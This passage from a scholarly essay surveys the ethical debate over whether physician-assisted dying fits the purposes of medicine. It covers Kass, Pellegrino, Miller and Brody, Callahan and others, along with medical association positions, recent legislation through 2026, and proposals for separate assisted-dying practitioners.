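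The profession mostly accepted enhancement where patients could pay, no outside authority objected and someone could describe the result as treatment. Its decisions had very little to do with whether appearance or performance is closer to the purposes of medicine. If anything, strength and endurance are closer to health than a fashionable appearance is.

The last of these conditions is now bringing performance drugs into ordinary practice. Hofmann gives "low T", or low testosterone, as an example of turning a biological condition into a disease to sell tests and treatments. Some men have a real deficiency, caused by damage to the testicles or the pituitary gland. In many others, testosterone has fallen with age or weight gain, and clinics offer them more of it, promising energy and strength. Anti-doping authorities generally refuse an exemption unless the deficiency has an organic cause,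 so a middle-aged amateur cyclist with a valid prescription can still fail a drug test.

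## Assisted dying: the arguments from the purposes of medicine

Unlike most people who ask for a facelift, most people who ask for help to die have a disease, and they often suffer badly from it. Helping them is therefore an accepted goal of medicine, but people dispute whether causing a patient's death can be a way of helping.

### The case for refusing

Leon Kass made the best-known case against assisted dying in *Neither for Love Nor Money*, a 1989 essay in The Public Interest. Dworkin (1998) wrote *The Nature of Medicine* to criticize the essay, but he called it the most influential defense of the view that doctors must not help patients die. He found that opponents of assisted dying in the major medical journals almost always cited it.

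Kass's first argument rests on his claim that healing is the essence of medicine. A surgeon may cut a body open to heal it, but a lethal drug destroys the living body that medicine exists to restore. This argument doesn't require doctors to prolong life in every case. Kass and Lund (1996), in *Physician-Assisted Suicide, Medical Ethics and the Future of the Medical Profession*, note that Hippocratic doctors did not treat patients they judged incurable, and they think doctors today should stop treatment that has become useless or degrading. In their view, a doctor who supplies a lethal drug has to intend the patient's death, whereas one who stops treatment intends only to end a pointless intrusion, and the disease then kills the patient.

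His second argument is that doctors must act for the patient's good, and only a living person can receive a good. In First Things' *Dehumanization Triumphant*, Kass denies that a doctor can serve a patient "by making him dead". He and Lund accept large doses of morphine for a patient with advanced cancer, even at some risk of hastening death, under the principle of double effect, which permits an act with a good aim even if it may also cause unintended harm. The doctor who gives morphine for pain wants the patient to live and feel the relief, while a doctor who gives a deliberate overdose ends the suffering by killing the patient.

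Kass and Lund also think the rule against killing protects patients from their doctors' failings. Doctors get tired of patients who do not improve. An exhausted resident who can think of death as a treatment may begin to consider it for the old woman a nursing home keeps sending back. A doctor who agrees to help someone die must also judge that the patient's life is not worth living, and medical training does not equip anyone to make that judgment. One doctor might help a patient who faced senility, while another might help only a patient in severe pain.

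Edmund Pellegrino put more weight on trust. In the Catholic Health Association's *A Response to Euthanasia Initiatives* (1994), he and John Harvey, another doctor at Georgetown University, set aside their religious objections because many fellow citizens did not share them. They describe the relationship between doctor and patient as a covenant in which the doctor promises to act for the patient's good and do no harm. Sick people depend on this promise because they cannot protect themselves. Pellegrino and Harvey argue that patients will trust doctors less if doctors may also kill, and that requiring the patient's consent will not restore that trust, because a frightened patient is easily swayed by a doctor who recommends death. In *Some Things Ought Never Be Done*, Pellegrino argues more generally that doctors cannot achieve the patient's good unless the relationship includes some absolute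 prohibitions.

The claim about trust is partly empirical, and the evidence for it is weak. In 2005 Mark Hall and colleagues published a survey of 1,117 American adults. Twenty percent agreed that they would trust their doctor less if the law allowed doctors to help patients die, and 58 percent disagreed. Older people and Black people were more likely to agree, although most of them did not. But people's predictions about their own trust may be wrong, and a healthy person answering a survey is not in the position Pellegrino had in mind.

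In *Medicine against Suicide*, Curlin and Tollefsen (2021) give a more recent defense that addresses those differences. Curlin, a hospice doctor, describes a man with advanced dementia, severe pneumonia and early septic shock. The man's brother and niece, who had cared for him at home for years, refused hospice care because they believed hospices hastened death with morphine and sedatives. Curlin could tell them that he would never intentionally cause a patient's death. He thinks this commitment also lets him use morphine freely, since families need not wonder whether he chose the dose to relieve breathlessness or to end a life.

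Curlin and Tollefsen contrast this family with Brittany Maynard, a 29-year-old with brain cancer who moved to Oregon and took a lethal prescription in 2014 to avoid losing her speech, movement and mental abilities. They argue that doctors cannot both help people like Maynard escape disability and keep the trust of people who already live with it. They add that those who use Oregon's law are overwhelmingly white and well-off, whereas the man's family, like most of Curlin's patients, was Black. This is a better argument than a general prediction that trust will collapse, because even a small loss of trust matters if it occurs among the patients with most reason to be afraid. But the family distrusted hospices in North Carolina, where assisted suicide was illegal, so a ban had not been enough to reassure them.

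### Miller and Brody's reply

Miller and Brody also accept that doctors have a duty not to kill patients or help them kill themselves, and that this duty comes from medicine itself. They deny only that it is absolute. They argue that assisted dying can serve one of medicine's goals, and that the four duties governing how doctors pursue those goals can all, in the end, permit it.

They answer Kass's claim about healing with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that games such as chess, football and solitaire share no single defining feature but resemble one another in overlapping ways. They think medicine is similar. A doctor who helps a dying patient decide which treatments to refuse heals nobody but is plainly doing medical work. They conclude that healing is one of several goals of medicine, and that helping patients achieve a peaceful death is another. When a patient cannot be healed and still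 asks to die after considering every kind of comfort care, a lethal drug may be the best remaining way to reach that goal.

Kass would say that the drug destroys the body a doctor must respect. Miller and Brody share his respect for the body, so they would refuse to blind their modern Oedipus. But helping the eighty-five-year-old woman in the nursing home to die serves a medical goal, which blinding him does not. She could tell her doctor that her body now brings her only suffering. Miller and Brody conclude that respect for the person takes precedence over respect for the person's body.

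The first of the four duties, competence, counts against assistance because good palliative care relieves most dying patients. A doctor who resorts to a lethal drug before trying such care is practicing badly. Some hospice doctors go further and say that competent care always makes assistance unnecessary. Miller and Brody reply that some patients suffer unbearably despite the best care. Doctors can sedate these patients until they die, but some want to stay alert or die at home, and Miller and Brody are not sure that making someone unconscious, possibly hastening death, is morally better than assisting.

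Curlin says that in more than ten years of hospice work he has never met a patient whose pain or other disabling symptoms he could not relieve by ordinary means. But he may be talking about a different kind of suffering from Miller and Brody. In the official Oregon figures that Curlin and Tollefsen cite, about nine in ten patients who asked for assisted suicide were concerned about losing autonomy, and only one in four were concerned about inadequate pain control. The duty of competence rules out nearly every request if only pain and similar symptoms count. But if humiliation and dependence also count, as they do for the woman in the nursing home, a fully competent doctor can still have nothing to offer that works.

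The second duty forbids disproportionate harm, and death usually seems the greatest harm. Miller and Brody point out that doctors already treat some deaths as the lesser harm when they withdraw life support. They also reject Kass's claim that only a living person can receive a benefit, arguing that removing an evil benefits someone even if that person never experiences the benefit.

Kass's claim also creates a problem for his own view. Suppose a doctor disconnects a ventilator from an unconscious patient, who dies within minutes. Most people, including Kass, would say the doctor may have acted for the patient's good, even though the patient does not live to enjoy being free of the machine. Kass can answer that this doctor did not intend the death. That difference may be important, but it concerns intention, so the argument about benefit no longer supports his view.

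Miller and Brody mention another benefit that even Kass's premise allows, the comfort of knowing there is a way out. At a Pew Forum debate on the tenth anniversary of Oregon's law, Barbara Coombs Lee, a former nurse who led the advocacy group Compassion & Choices, said that families often described a dying relative who slept, ate and joked again after learning the option existed. Many patients never took the drug, and they were alive to receive this benefit. Kass replied at the debate that the option also affects patients who do not want it, because it influences every later decision about their care.

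The third duty is not to misrepresent medicine. Doctors should prescribe what a patient's condition calls for, and no condition calls for death the way an infection calls for antibiotics. Miller and Brody admit that assisted dying is never "medically indicated" in this sense and lies outside standard practice. They compare it to clinical research, in which doctors also depart from standard practice, under regulations and with a committee's approval. Litton later used the same comparison to defend doctors who take part in executions, so the comparison alone cannot show that an act is compatible with professional integrity. Miller and Brody's argument also depends on the patient's suffering and request, which they think an execution lacks.

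Fidelity, the fourth duty, forbids doctors to abuse a patient's trust or abandon the patient. Miller and Brody agree that trust would suffer if doctors could decide for themselves which patients needed to die. They think it doesn't have to suffer if the patient is competent, knows the alternatives and makes the request, since the doctor then acts as the patient's agent. Pellegrino would answer that sick people are too easily influenced for this to protect them much. Miller and Brody acknowledge that danger, and ask doctors to discuss the request thoroughly enough to tell a considered decision from one caused by fear or depression.

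Both sides appeal to the duty not to abandon patients. A hasty lethal prescription abandons a patient who needed palliative care, which takes more time and effort, but Miller and Brody think an absolute ban abandons those whom palliative care fails. They cite Timothy Quill, a doctor who prescribed barbiturates to a patient he called Diane. She died alone, and Quill later wondered whether she had struggled in her last hour. Miller and Brody conclude that if assistance is legitimate, the doctor should be present at the death. Kass and Lund predict that if a patient vomits up the pills or cannot swallow them, a doctor who has committed himself to the patient's death will give an injection, and assisted suicide will become euthanasia.

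Kass also knew that a request can be hard to interpret. He told the Pew audience that a member of his family had asked him for poison every day for seven years. When this relative caught pneumonia, Kass said that going to the hospital was not necessary, but the relative chose to go. The case shows that even a persistent request may be ambivalent, though it cannot show that most requests are.

If Miller and Brody are right, a doctor may help a patient die as a last resort without violating professional integrity. A doctor who morally opposes assisted dying could still refuse on grounds of conscience, but could no longer claim that every doctor should refuse.

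### Why the patient's wish is not enough

Miller and Brody test the limits of their position on a case from a documentary about euthanasia in the Netherlands, which American public television broadcast in March 1993. A forty-one-year-old man with HIV, who was not yet seriously ill, wanted to avoid the suffering that AIDS would bring. He persuaded his reluctant doctor to help him die.

They think the doctor was wrong to help, because with good care the man could probably have lived at least a few more years with a reasonable quality of life. They do not call his decision irrational, and they say he remained free to kill himself. But once he asked a doctor for help, they argue, the doctor had to be convinced that death was the best option for him, and it was too soon to be convinced of that. They could not have known how much stronger the case for caution would become from 1996, when combinations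 of drugs began to turn HIV into a condition that people could live with for decades.

This limit exposes Miller and Brody to the objection that the doctor must judge whether a life is worth living. They say that doctor and patient must negotiate, and that the doctor should take the patient's view of his life seriously. But when they disagree about whether a reasonable quality of life remains, the doctor's view can prevail. Kass and Lund would say that the doctor is then applying a private standard. If the doctor does not judge, he becomes the "morally neutral technician" whom Miller and Brody reject.

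In *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy*, Donaldson (2026) argues that the doctor should judge the request for assisted dying. He is responding to people who think a patient's autonomous request should be enough. One of them, Braun, worries that any further requirement implies that some lives are worth living and others are not. Another, Holzman, thinks no doctor can judge objectively whether someone else's suffering is unbearable.

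In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love an act because it is pious or whether it is pious because they love it. Donaldson asks a similar question about a patient's choice to die. If helping is right only because the patient chose to die, even an arbitrary choice would justify it. If it is right because the patient has good reasons, those reasons justify the help, and other people can examine them. Donaldson thinks that a doctor who examines them treats the patient as a moral agent, while one who just complies treats the patient as a consumer.

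Patients may refuse treatment even for bad reasons because, as Donaldson explains, forcing treatment on someone is a serious wrong in itself. But a patient who asks for help to die wants the doctor to share a goal. He compares assisted dying to a marriage, which needs both people's agreement, whoever proposes.

Supporters of an autonomy-only rule could reply that a competent person's reasons are nobody else's business, and that they never thought choosing to die makes dying good. A librarian can find a book for someone without approving of the reader's purpose. This reasoning works well for small favors, but most people would hesitate to apply it to a request for death, and Miller and Brody's reluctance about the man with HIV shows why.

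Donaldson's argument gives less support to claims about whether assisted dying belongs to medicine, because his standard of human flourishing and virtue applies to anyone who receives such a request, including a friend or a nurse. If one doctor cannot share a patient's reasons and a colleague can, the first doctor's refusal seems to rest more on personal conscience than on professional grounds.

### Callahan and the goal of a peaceful death

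Miller and Brody list a peaceful death among the goals of medicine. They argue that this does not assume their conclusion, because Daniel Callahan, a cofounder of the Hastings Center, accepts the goal but rejects assisted dying. His *Reason, Self-determination, and Physician-Assisted Suicide* (2002) shows how someone can hold both positions.

Callahan says he can imagine situations in which he would want a doctor's help to die, and he agrees that modern medicine has made it harder to die peacefully. But he blames that on medicine's ambition to control death, and he thinks assisted dying carries that ambition further.

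Callahan distinguishes two levels of suffering. At the first, illness makes people anxious and afraid, and doctors should do everything they can to help. At the second, a patient finds that life has lost its meaning or cannot accept the loss of control. He thinks that doctors have no expertise in these problems and should not try to solve them with lethal drugs. Medicine may relieve "the problems of illness, not the problems of life itself". A doctor can still keep such a patient comfortable and stay with her.

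Callahan's position proves that the goal of "helping patients achieve a peaceful death" does not logically entail assisted dying. It also shows that the goal is ambiguous. It may mean making death peaceful when it comes, which Callahan accepts, or it may include bringing death about so that it will be peaceful, which is the reading Miller and Brody need. Their list of goals does not assume their conclusion, but they must defend the broader reading before the list can support it.

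Callahan's distinction between problems of illness and problems of life is hard to apply to the woman in the nursing home, and he admits that the line is not sharp. Her misery seems to be a problem of illness, because disease caused her blindness and incontinence, but her belief that there is no point in continuing seems to be a problem of life. If Callahan classes her case as a problem of life, he has to tell her that the worst effect of her illness is not medicine's concern.

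Supporters of assisted dying usually require that the patient be suffering and make a competent request. Callahan also argues that this combination is arbitrary. He asks why the patient must be suffering if self-determination justifies assistance, and why someone with dementia who cannot ask should be denied the same relief if suffering justifies it.

Surgery suggests an answer to the first question. A surgeon needs both a medical reason to operate and the patient's consent, and few people find this arbitrary. But surgery makes the second question harder, because relatives can consent to an operation for a patient who cannot. Someone who defends assisted dying by comparing it to other medical care has to explain why relatives could not also request an assisted death for such a patient. One explanation is that death is irreversible and people often misjudge what another person would want.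 That is a good reason for caution, but it does not come from the goal of a peaceful death.

Kass and Lund thought that Dutch practice had already followed Callahan's logic. They cite a survey of deaths in the Netherlands in 1990 that found about 2,300 cases of voluntary euthanasia and more than 1,000 in which doctors had ended a life without the patient's request. Coombs Lee answered at the Pew debate that American doctors would describe many such deaths as side effects of pain relief or sedation. In 2017, Agnes van der Heide and colleagues reported that the share of Dutch deaths in which doctors ended a life without an explicit request had fallen from 0.8 percent in 1990 to 0.3 percent in 2015, although the country had legalized euthanasia in 2002. The arguments for assisted dying may have the implications Callahan describes, but Dutch doctors did not act on them more often over time.

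### Whether the goal covers severe depression

In 1995 Miller and Brody accepted assistance in dying for patients who were already dying. They also accepted it for people with an incurable and debilitating condition, as long as treatable depression was not clouding their judgment. Their position left open what a doctor should do when depression is the incurable condition.

Udo Schuklenk and Suzanne van de Vathorst argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2015 that laws on assisted dying discriminate unfairly if they exclude competent patients whose depression has not responded to treatment and who find their lives permanently not worth living. Miller opposed them in a commentary, and they replied in *Physician-assisted death does not violate professional integrity* (2015).

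Miller agreed with Schuklenk and van de Vathorst that some of these patients are competent to ask for help in dying, and that such a request could be rational. He also generally supported assisted dying for people who would soon die whatever doctors did. But he argued that assistance must also fit medicine's proper goals and doctors' duties, and he thought that helping severely depressed patients die would violate professional integrity. Schuklenk and van de Vathorst rejected this appeal to medicine's goals. They also objected to his definition of terminal illness, because amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and some prostate cancers kill people predictably but can take years.

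Miller's appeal to goals is hard to reconcile with his earlier paper. Depression is a disease, and relieving the suffering it causes is an ordinary medical task. Limiting the goal of a peaceful death to people who are already dying would exclude patients with depression, but it would also exclude the woman in the nursing home, who was not terminally ill. If the goal covers her, it is hard to see why it should exclude someone whose depression has lasted thirty years and resisted every treatment.

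Miller has a better argument based on the four duties. Psychiatrists usually call depression treatment-resistant once two adequate courses of medication have failed, which leaves many treatments to try. Even after those have failed, doctors find it hard to predict which patients will recover. A doctor who helped such a patient die might therefore act prematurely, as the Dutch doctor did with the man who had HIV. Hopelessness is also a symptom of depression, so a doctor has particular reason to doubt a patient's belief that nothing will help. These are strong reasons to refuse most such requests, but not all, since a doctor may eventually run out of treatments and Miller conceded that some of the patients are competent.

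### When relieving suffering conflicts with preserving life

Like Pellegrino, Hilliard (2000), in *The Moral and Legal Status of Physician-Assisted Death*, appeals to medicine's traditional goals and to the trust between doctors and patients, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Hilliard argues that the most important of those goals is to relieve pain and suffering, and that this goal can justify active help in dying. The philosopher Robert Young also argues that assistance is compatible with what medicine demands of doctors, in *Professional integrity and voluntary medically assisted death*, a chapter of his 2007 book on medically assisted death.

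Everyone in this debate thinks doctors should relieve suffering and preserve life. With most patients they can do both. The two aims conflict when a patient's suffering will end only with her death, and the case for or against assisted dying then depends on which aim has priority.

A fixed ranking of preserving life and relieving suffering gives unacceptable results, whichever comes first. If preserving life always came first, doctors could never withdraw a ventilator or risk shortening a life with morphine, both of which Kass, Callahan, and Curlin and Tollefsen allow. If relieving suffering always came first, Curlin and Tollefsen argue, a lethal drug would no longer be a last resort. It ends suffering more reliably than palliative care, so a doctor might have to offer it early. Miller and Brody reject that as firmly as their opponents do.

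Both sides therefore weigh life against suffering, but the opponents rule out any act that requires a doctor to intend a patient's death, however much the patient is suffering. Miller and Brody treat that intention as a very strong reason against acting, but one that extreme suffering can outweigh. Curlin and Tollefsen try to derive the absolute rule from medicine's purpose. They argue that medicine aims at health, so a doctor must never intentionally damage anyone's health. Yet a transplant surgeon deliberately removes a healthy kidney from a living donor. Curlin and Tollefsen could call the damage a side effect of saving the recipient, but the donor's loss of a working organ is hard to separate from what the surgeon intends.

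They also have a simpler reason, that nobody may kill an innocent person or help one commit suicide, and they put it first when they sum up their case. Anyone who accepts this principle can reject assisted dying without a theory of medicine. Miller and Brody also rely on a general principle, that a patient can waive the right not to be killed. If patients cannot waive it, no account of medicine's goals will make a lethal prescription acceptable.

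## Who decides whether assisted dying is a doctor's job

Doctors and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether medicine's purposes allow assisted dying. Lawmakers have had to act anyway, so much of the debate is now about who has the authority to decide: individual doctors, the profession as a whole, or the public through its legislatures and courts.

The answer may depend on how the help is organized. The physician Steven Miles distinguished four arrangements, ranging from one doctor helping a patient privately to a law that gives doctors sole authority to help. One could judge Timothy Quill's decision to prescribe barbiturates for Diane by looking at the two of them. The profession takes on much more under a law that gives doctors sole authority. Enough doctors must always be willing to help, doctors must judge who qualifies, and patients have nowhere else to go if doctors refuse.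 Someone could think Quill acted well and still oppose such a law.

In 2001 the US attorney general, John Ashcroft, declared that nowhere in the country was assisting a suicide a "legitimate medical purpose" for prescribing a controlled drug. Oregon doctors who prescribed one for that purpose could therefore lose their authority to prescribe such drugs. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled against the government, by six votes to three, because Congress had not given the attorney general the power to make that decision. The court did not decide whether he was right about medicine.

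### The positions of the medical associations

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes assisted dying, and its code calls assisted suicide "fundamentally incompatible with the physician's role as healer". A doctor quoted in the National Catholic Register's *AMA Stands Firm Against Doctor-Assisted Suicide as Lawmakers Push Forward* took those words as a warning not to let the practice spread. According to The College Fix, AMA delegates have rejected proposals to become neutral and to delete the rule that doctors must not take part. In June 2025 they kept the association's opposition but also adopted a policy against suing or prosecuting doctors who legally assist. The AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee on Ethics and Bylaws* (2025) records that an attempt to remove the word "legally" from that policy failed because the change would have conflicted with the code.

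The AMA's ethics council had already softened the position in 2019. It kept the code's opinion on assisted suicide but said that thoughtful, morally admirable people disagree about the practice. It also pointed doctors who support assisted suicide to the code's opinion on conscience. In practice, the AMA comes close to leaving assisted dying to each doctor's conscience. It makes no such allowance for executions and treats refusing to take part as every doctor's duty.

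The World Medical Association, a federation of national associations, declared in 2019 that it firmly opposed euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide. It added that nobody should force a doctor to take part in either or to refer a patient for them.

The British Medical Association (BMA), a professional association and trade union, has changed its position on assisted dying more than once. It dropped its opposition in 2005 and restored it a year later. In 2012 its delegates rejected a motion that assisted dying was "a matter for society and not for the medical profession", according to BioEdge's *BMA maintains official opposition to assisted suicide*. In September 2021 delegates voted by 149 to 145, with eight abstentions, to make the association neutral. In a survey of members the year before, 40 percent wanted the BMA to support a change in the law, 33 percent wanted it to oppose one,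 and 21 percent wanted it to be neutral.

The BMA's *Physician-assisted dying* defines neutrality as neither supporting nor opposing attempts to change the law. The Christian Institute's *BMA votes narrowly to end opposition to assisted suicide* reports that Ilora Finlay, a palliative care doctor who sits in the House of Lords, called neutrality a "fig leaf" and predicted that it would lead to legalization. She had a point, because legislators can no longer cite the BMA as a reason to vote no. But the BMA's members are so evenly divided that opposing a bill in their name would mislead legislators.

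The BMA is neutral about the law, but it firmly believes that assisted dying should not be part of a doctor's standard work, that only doctors who opt in should provide it, and that a separate service should arrange it. In June 2026 its delegates voted that any law should specify that assisted dying "is not a medical treatment" (BMA, 2026). They rejected a proposal to have the justice ministry oversee assisted dying instead of the health department.

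British doctors have a legal duty to tell patients about reasonable treatment options. If the law counted assisted dying as a treatment, a doctor might have to mention it to every eligible patient, including those it would frighten. The BMA wants the law to rule out any duty to mention assisted dying, but it also opposes a ban on doctors raising the subject, because patients often hint at it when they cannot bring themselves to ask.

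The AMA and the BMA therefore disagree less about medicine than their official positions suggest. Both deny that helping patients die is an ordinary part of a doctor's role. The AMA concludes that doctors should not do it, while the BMA concludes that willing doctors may do it in addition to their ordinary work.

### The laws and the doctors who take part

In Canada, 16,499 people had an assisted death in 2024, or 5.1 percent of all deaths, according to Health Canada. Almost all of them received an injection from a clinician. In Oregon, where patients must take the drug themselves, doctors wrote 607 prescriptions that year, and 376 people died after taking the drug, about 1 percent of deaths in the state.

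Few doctors in Canada or Oregon take part in assisted dying. In 2022, Canada had about 96,000 doctors, and Health Canada counted 1,837 people, most of them doctors, who provided an assisted death. Oregon has more than 10,000 doctors, and 167 of them wrote all of the state's assisted dying prescriptions in 2023. Many of the other 98 percent never receive a request, and some pass requests to colleagues who do this work regularly, so their absence from these figures does not mean they refused.

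In the Netherlands, by contrast, a patient's own family doctor usually provides the help. In a survey of Dutch doctors that Eva Bolt and colleagues published in 2015, 85 percent could conceive of granting a request from a patient with cancer, but only 34 percent from a patient with a psychiatric disease. Most Dutch doctors evidently see no general conflict between assisted dying and their role. This makes it hard to argue that doctors cannot combine assisted dying with their other work, though the answers do not prove the doctors right about their role.

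Several governments and electorates made decisions about assisted dying in 2025 and 2026.

| Place | What happened |
|---|---|
| Delaware, Illinois and New York | Delaware became the twelfth US jurisdiction to allow it in May 2025; Illinois followed in December and New York in early 2026 |
| Uruguay | Legislators legalized euthanasia in October 2025 |
| Slovenia | Voters rejected a new law in a referendum in November 2025 |
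| Victoria, Australia | In November 2025 legislators repealed a ban on doctors raising the subject, with effect from April 2027 |
| Isle of Man | The parliament passed a bill in March 2025 and amended it in June 2026; it was awaiting royal assent that August |
| Jersey | The assembly passed a law in February 2026, which should take effect in late 2027 |
| Scotland | The parliament rejected a bill at its final stage in 2026 |
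| France | Legislators backed a bill in July 2026; in September it still faced a constitutional review |

Jersey's law creates a legal risk for doctors in England, who treat many of the island's patients. The BMA warns that a specialist in England who appears to encourage one of these patients to have an assisted death in Jersey could be committing a crime under the Suicide Act 1961, even though the same conversation would be lawful on the island.

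### The two bills in England and Wales

Kim Leadbeater, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the first of two bills in 2024. It would have let adults with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. The House of Commons backed it by 330 votes to 275 that November and by 314 to 291 on June 20, 2025. The bill then went to the unelected House of Lords, where it ran out of time on April 24, 2026.

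Lauren Edwards, another Labour member, introduced a nearly identical bill on June 17, and Parliament published its text on July 16. Keeping the text the same was a tactic for passing the bill without the Lords' consent. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *RCPsych update on the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026) explains that the Parliament Acts allow this if the Commons passes a bill in two successive sessions in substantially the same form. Nobody had ever used this procedure for a bill that did not come from the government.

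The Commons rejected the bill on September 11 by 286 votes to 270 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*). Compared with June 2025, votes in favor fell by 44 and votes against by five, so the bill failed because it lost supporters. Thirty-seven Labour members who had voted for the first bill at its last Commons stage did not vote for the second (Mullock, 2026, *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*).

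Doctors had given members several reasons to hesitate. The Royal College of Psychiatrists was neutral on the principle, which it said Parliament should decide, but it objected to the role the bill gave psychiatrists. Its stated concerns included unanswered questions about safeguarding people with mental illness, and it briefed members jointly with the colleges that represent physicians and family doctors. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and member of Parliament, told colleagues that his predictions of whether someone has six months to live are wrong as often as they are right. More than 140 health workers in Yorkshire opposed the bill because they thought it would endanger vulnerable patients while palliative care was short of money, according to The Catholic Herald's *More than 140 medics across Yorkshire oppose assisted suicide Bill*. The British Geriatrics Society said it was pleased with the result.

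No one can say how many votes these objections changed. The government let its members vote as they wished, and there were other influences. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not vote, but he had said that hospices needed proper funding before the law changed. Mullock thinks this may have influenced some Labour members.

The medical objections in the debate were mostly about whether the bill was safe, whether doctors could make the predictions it required and whether the health service could afford it. A doctor could share all these worries and still think assisted dying was compatible with medicine. But the question of whose job it was arose in a practical form. Mullock notes that the bill left open who would provide the service, where, and how it would relate to existing care. Ministers were to settle much of this after Parliament had approved the law.

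### A separate assisted dying practitioner

While Parliament was considering the first bill, Barker, Fritz and Ruck Keene (2025), in *Why administration of lethal drugs should not be the role of the doctor*, proposed that if assisted dying is legal, a new profession of "assisted dying practitioners" should provide the lethal drug instead of doctors. They took no position on whether it should be legal.

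Barker and colleagues divide the work the bill gave doctors into four parts. A doctor would discuss the patient's reasons and the alternatives, assess whether the patient was capable of deciding, and give expert evidence about the illness and its likely course. Barker and colleagues think doctors are well placed to do these three things, which resemble what doctors already do for patients, courts and insurers. They object to the fourth part, in which a doctor prescribes and provides the drug and stays until the patient dies.

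Barker and colleagues support this division by comparing the ultimate goals of the two roles. They adopt the philosopher Alex Broadbent's view that medicine has one ultimate goal, cure, which he defines broadly as changing the course of a disease for the better. Preventing disease serves the same goal. The assisted dying practitioner's goal would be a good assisted death, and the bill described the procedure as having "failed" if the patient did not die. Both practitioners would care about the patient's welfare and respect their choices, but Barker and colleagues think this does little to show that the roles are the same, because general morality requires it of everyone.

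The two roles also need different skills. No doctor in the UK has experience choosing and giving drugs in order to kill. Nurses often have more practice giving medicine for pain and breathlessness at home, and social workers can assess whether someone is able to decide. Death doulas, who support dying people and their families, may be better at bereavement care. The practitioner would also need training in pharmacology, because about one patient in nine in Oregon has a complication such as a seizure or regurgitation. Barker and colleagues want the new profession to do its own research on which drugs work best for which patients.

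This part of the argument is convincing, but it shows only that the practitioner need not be a doctor. Canada already lets nurse practitioners provide assisted deaths. To show that the practitioner should not be a doctor, Barker and colleagues need their claim that medicine's ultimate goal is cure, which is doubtful. They say it is hard to find legitimate symptom relief that does not improve the course of a disease at least a little. But a doctor who gives morphine to someone who is struggling to breathe and has hours to live is plainly practicing medicine, even though the disease goes on as before.

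They answer several other objections:

- Palliative care may seem to show that doctors already hasten death. They reply that opioids given according to national guidelines do not shorten life, and that sedating patients until they die is not routine in the UK.
- Medicine's goals can change. They agree, but think doctors should change them openly and for good ethical reasons. They do not want the change to come about as a side effect of Parliament's debate about a right to die.
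- Doctors perform abortions, which many once opposed. They reply that British abortion law aims to protect the life and health of the pregnant woman, whereas an assisted dying practitioner intends to end the patient's life.
- Few people might want the job. They point to the welcome that death doulas have received.

Vets are a more difficult comparison, because they both heal and kill animals. Barker and colleagues reply that killing has been part of a vet's duties from the start, that students know this when they enroll, and that the profession's main goal is arguably comfort rather than cure. But Franklin McMillan, whom they cite for that goal, uses the duty to kill as evidence for it. If a profession's accepted duties are evidence of its goals, a Dutch doctor could argue that the goals of medicine in the Netherlands now include a peaceful death at the patient's request.

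They also consider doctors who want to do both jobs. A British family doctor may practice homeopathy, but only as a homeopath in a distinct practice. Similarly, a doctor might train as an assisted dying practitioner and work outside medical settings, perhaps only with people they had never treated. This would make the two roles easier to tell apart but could deprive a dying patient of the doctor they know best. The BMA's separate service would avoid that loss, because a willing doctor could still help their own patient.

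Switzerland comes closest to separating assisted dying from the doctor's job. Swiss law punishes people who help with a suicide only if they act from selfish motives, so the helper does not have to be a doctor. In most cases a volunteer from a right-to-die organization is with the patient at the end. But the drug needs a prescription, so a doctor still has to assess the patient and write one.

| Task | Bill for England and Wales | Barker and colleagues' proposal | Switzerland |
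|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the patient | Two doctors, then an expert panel | Doctors, as expert advisers | A doctor |
| Prescribing the drug | A doctor | The practitioner | A doctor |
| Staying with the patient | A doctor | The practitioner | Usually a trained volunteer |

In Switzerland, people without medical degrees accompany assisted deaths, but this does not show that they could take over the prescribing, which is the task Barker and colleagues most want to move away from doctors. Barker and colleagues quote a Swiss doctor who asked how it was possible that "at times we can be physicians and at times assistants in suicide". The remark comes from a study of palliative care doctors, who are probably among the least comfortable with assisting. At least one of them felt a conflict between the two roles, but the Dutch survey suggests that many doctors do not.

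The proposal also leaves doctors deeply involved. If helping someone die goes against a doctor's purpose, certifying that a patient qualifies seems to contribute to the same end. Barker and colleagues could reply that the doctor only gives evidence and someone else decides. The AMA uses that reasoning in its code, which lets doctors testify about whether a prisoner is fit for execution. An opponent such as Curlin would probably still refuse both tasks. Prisons that replaced doctors at executions often ended up with people with less training, so the proposal would protect patients only if the new practitioners were properly trained.

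### Referring patients to someone willing

A doctor who refuses to help a patient die may still have to refer the patient to someone who will. Ontario's medical regulator requires an "effective referral", which means putting the patient in touch with a willing and available clinician or agency. Christian doctors' groups challenged the requirement, and the province's court of appeal upheld it in 2019. The judges accepted that the rule burdened the doctors' religious freedom but thought vulnerable patients needed it to get care. The World Medical Association opposes any obligation to refer.

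Whether a duty to refer makes sense depends on whether the refusal is professional or conscientious. If doctors who refuse assisted dying are right that no doctor should provide it, the duty requires them to arrange what they regard as malpractice. If their refusal is conscientious, referral is a compromise between their beliefs and the patient's access to assisted dying. Ontario's regulator in effect decided that the refusals were conscientious when it required referral.

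Some doctors who conscientiously refuse to assist a death think that referring the patient would still make them complicit. Under the AMA's code, doctors should generally refer patients for treatment they decline to provide, but a doctor whose deep convictions also rule out referral may instead give impartial guidance on how patients can find out about their options.

The BMA's solution is an official information service that unwilling doctors could direct patients to and that patients could also contact themselves. The BMA also wants doctors to be able to decline for any reason, so that nobody has to prove that an objection is a matter of conscience. A doctor might believe that assisted dying is outside medicine, or might find the work too distressing. Leadbeater's bill and Jersey's law both included this general right to decline, but it works only if enough other doctors opt in.

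### The German argument about professional authority

Barker and colleagues worry that Parliament will change medicine's goals without the profession's agreement. In *Same same but different*, Salloch (2016) worries about the opposite, that doctors will settle a public question by themselves. Her example is Germany, where assisting a suicide was not generally a crime. In 2011 the German Medical Association nevertheless added a ban on doctors' assistance to its model professional code. By 2016, ten of the country's 17 regional medical chambers had adopted the ban, making it binding on every doctor in their territory. A doctor could therefore face a professional penalty in one region for something allowed in another.

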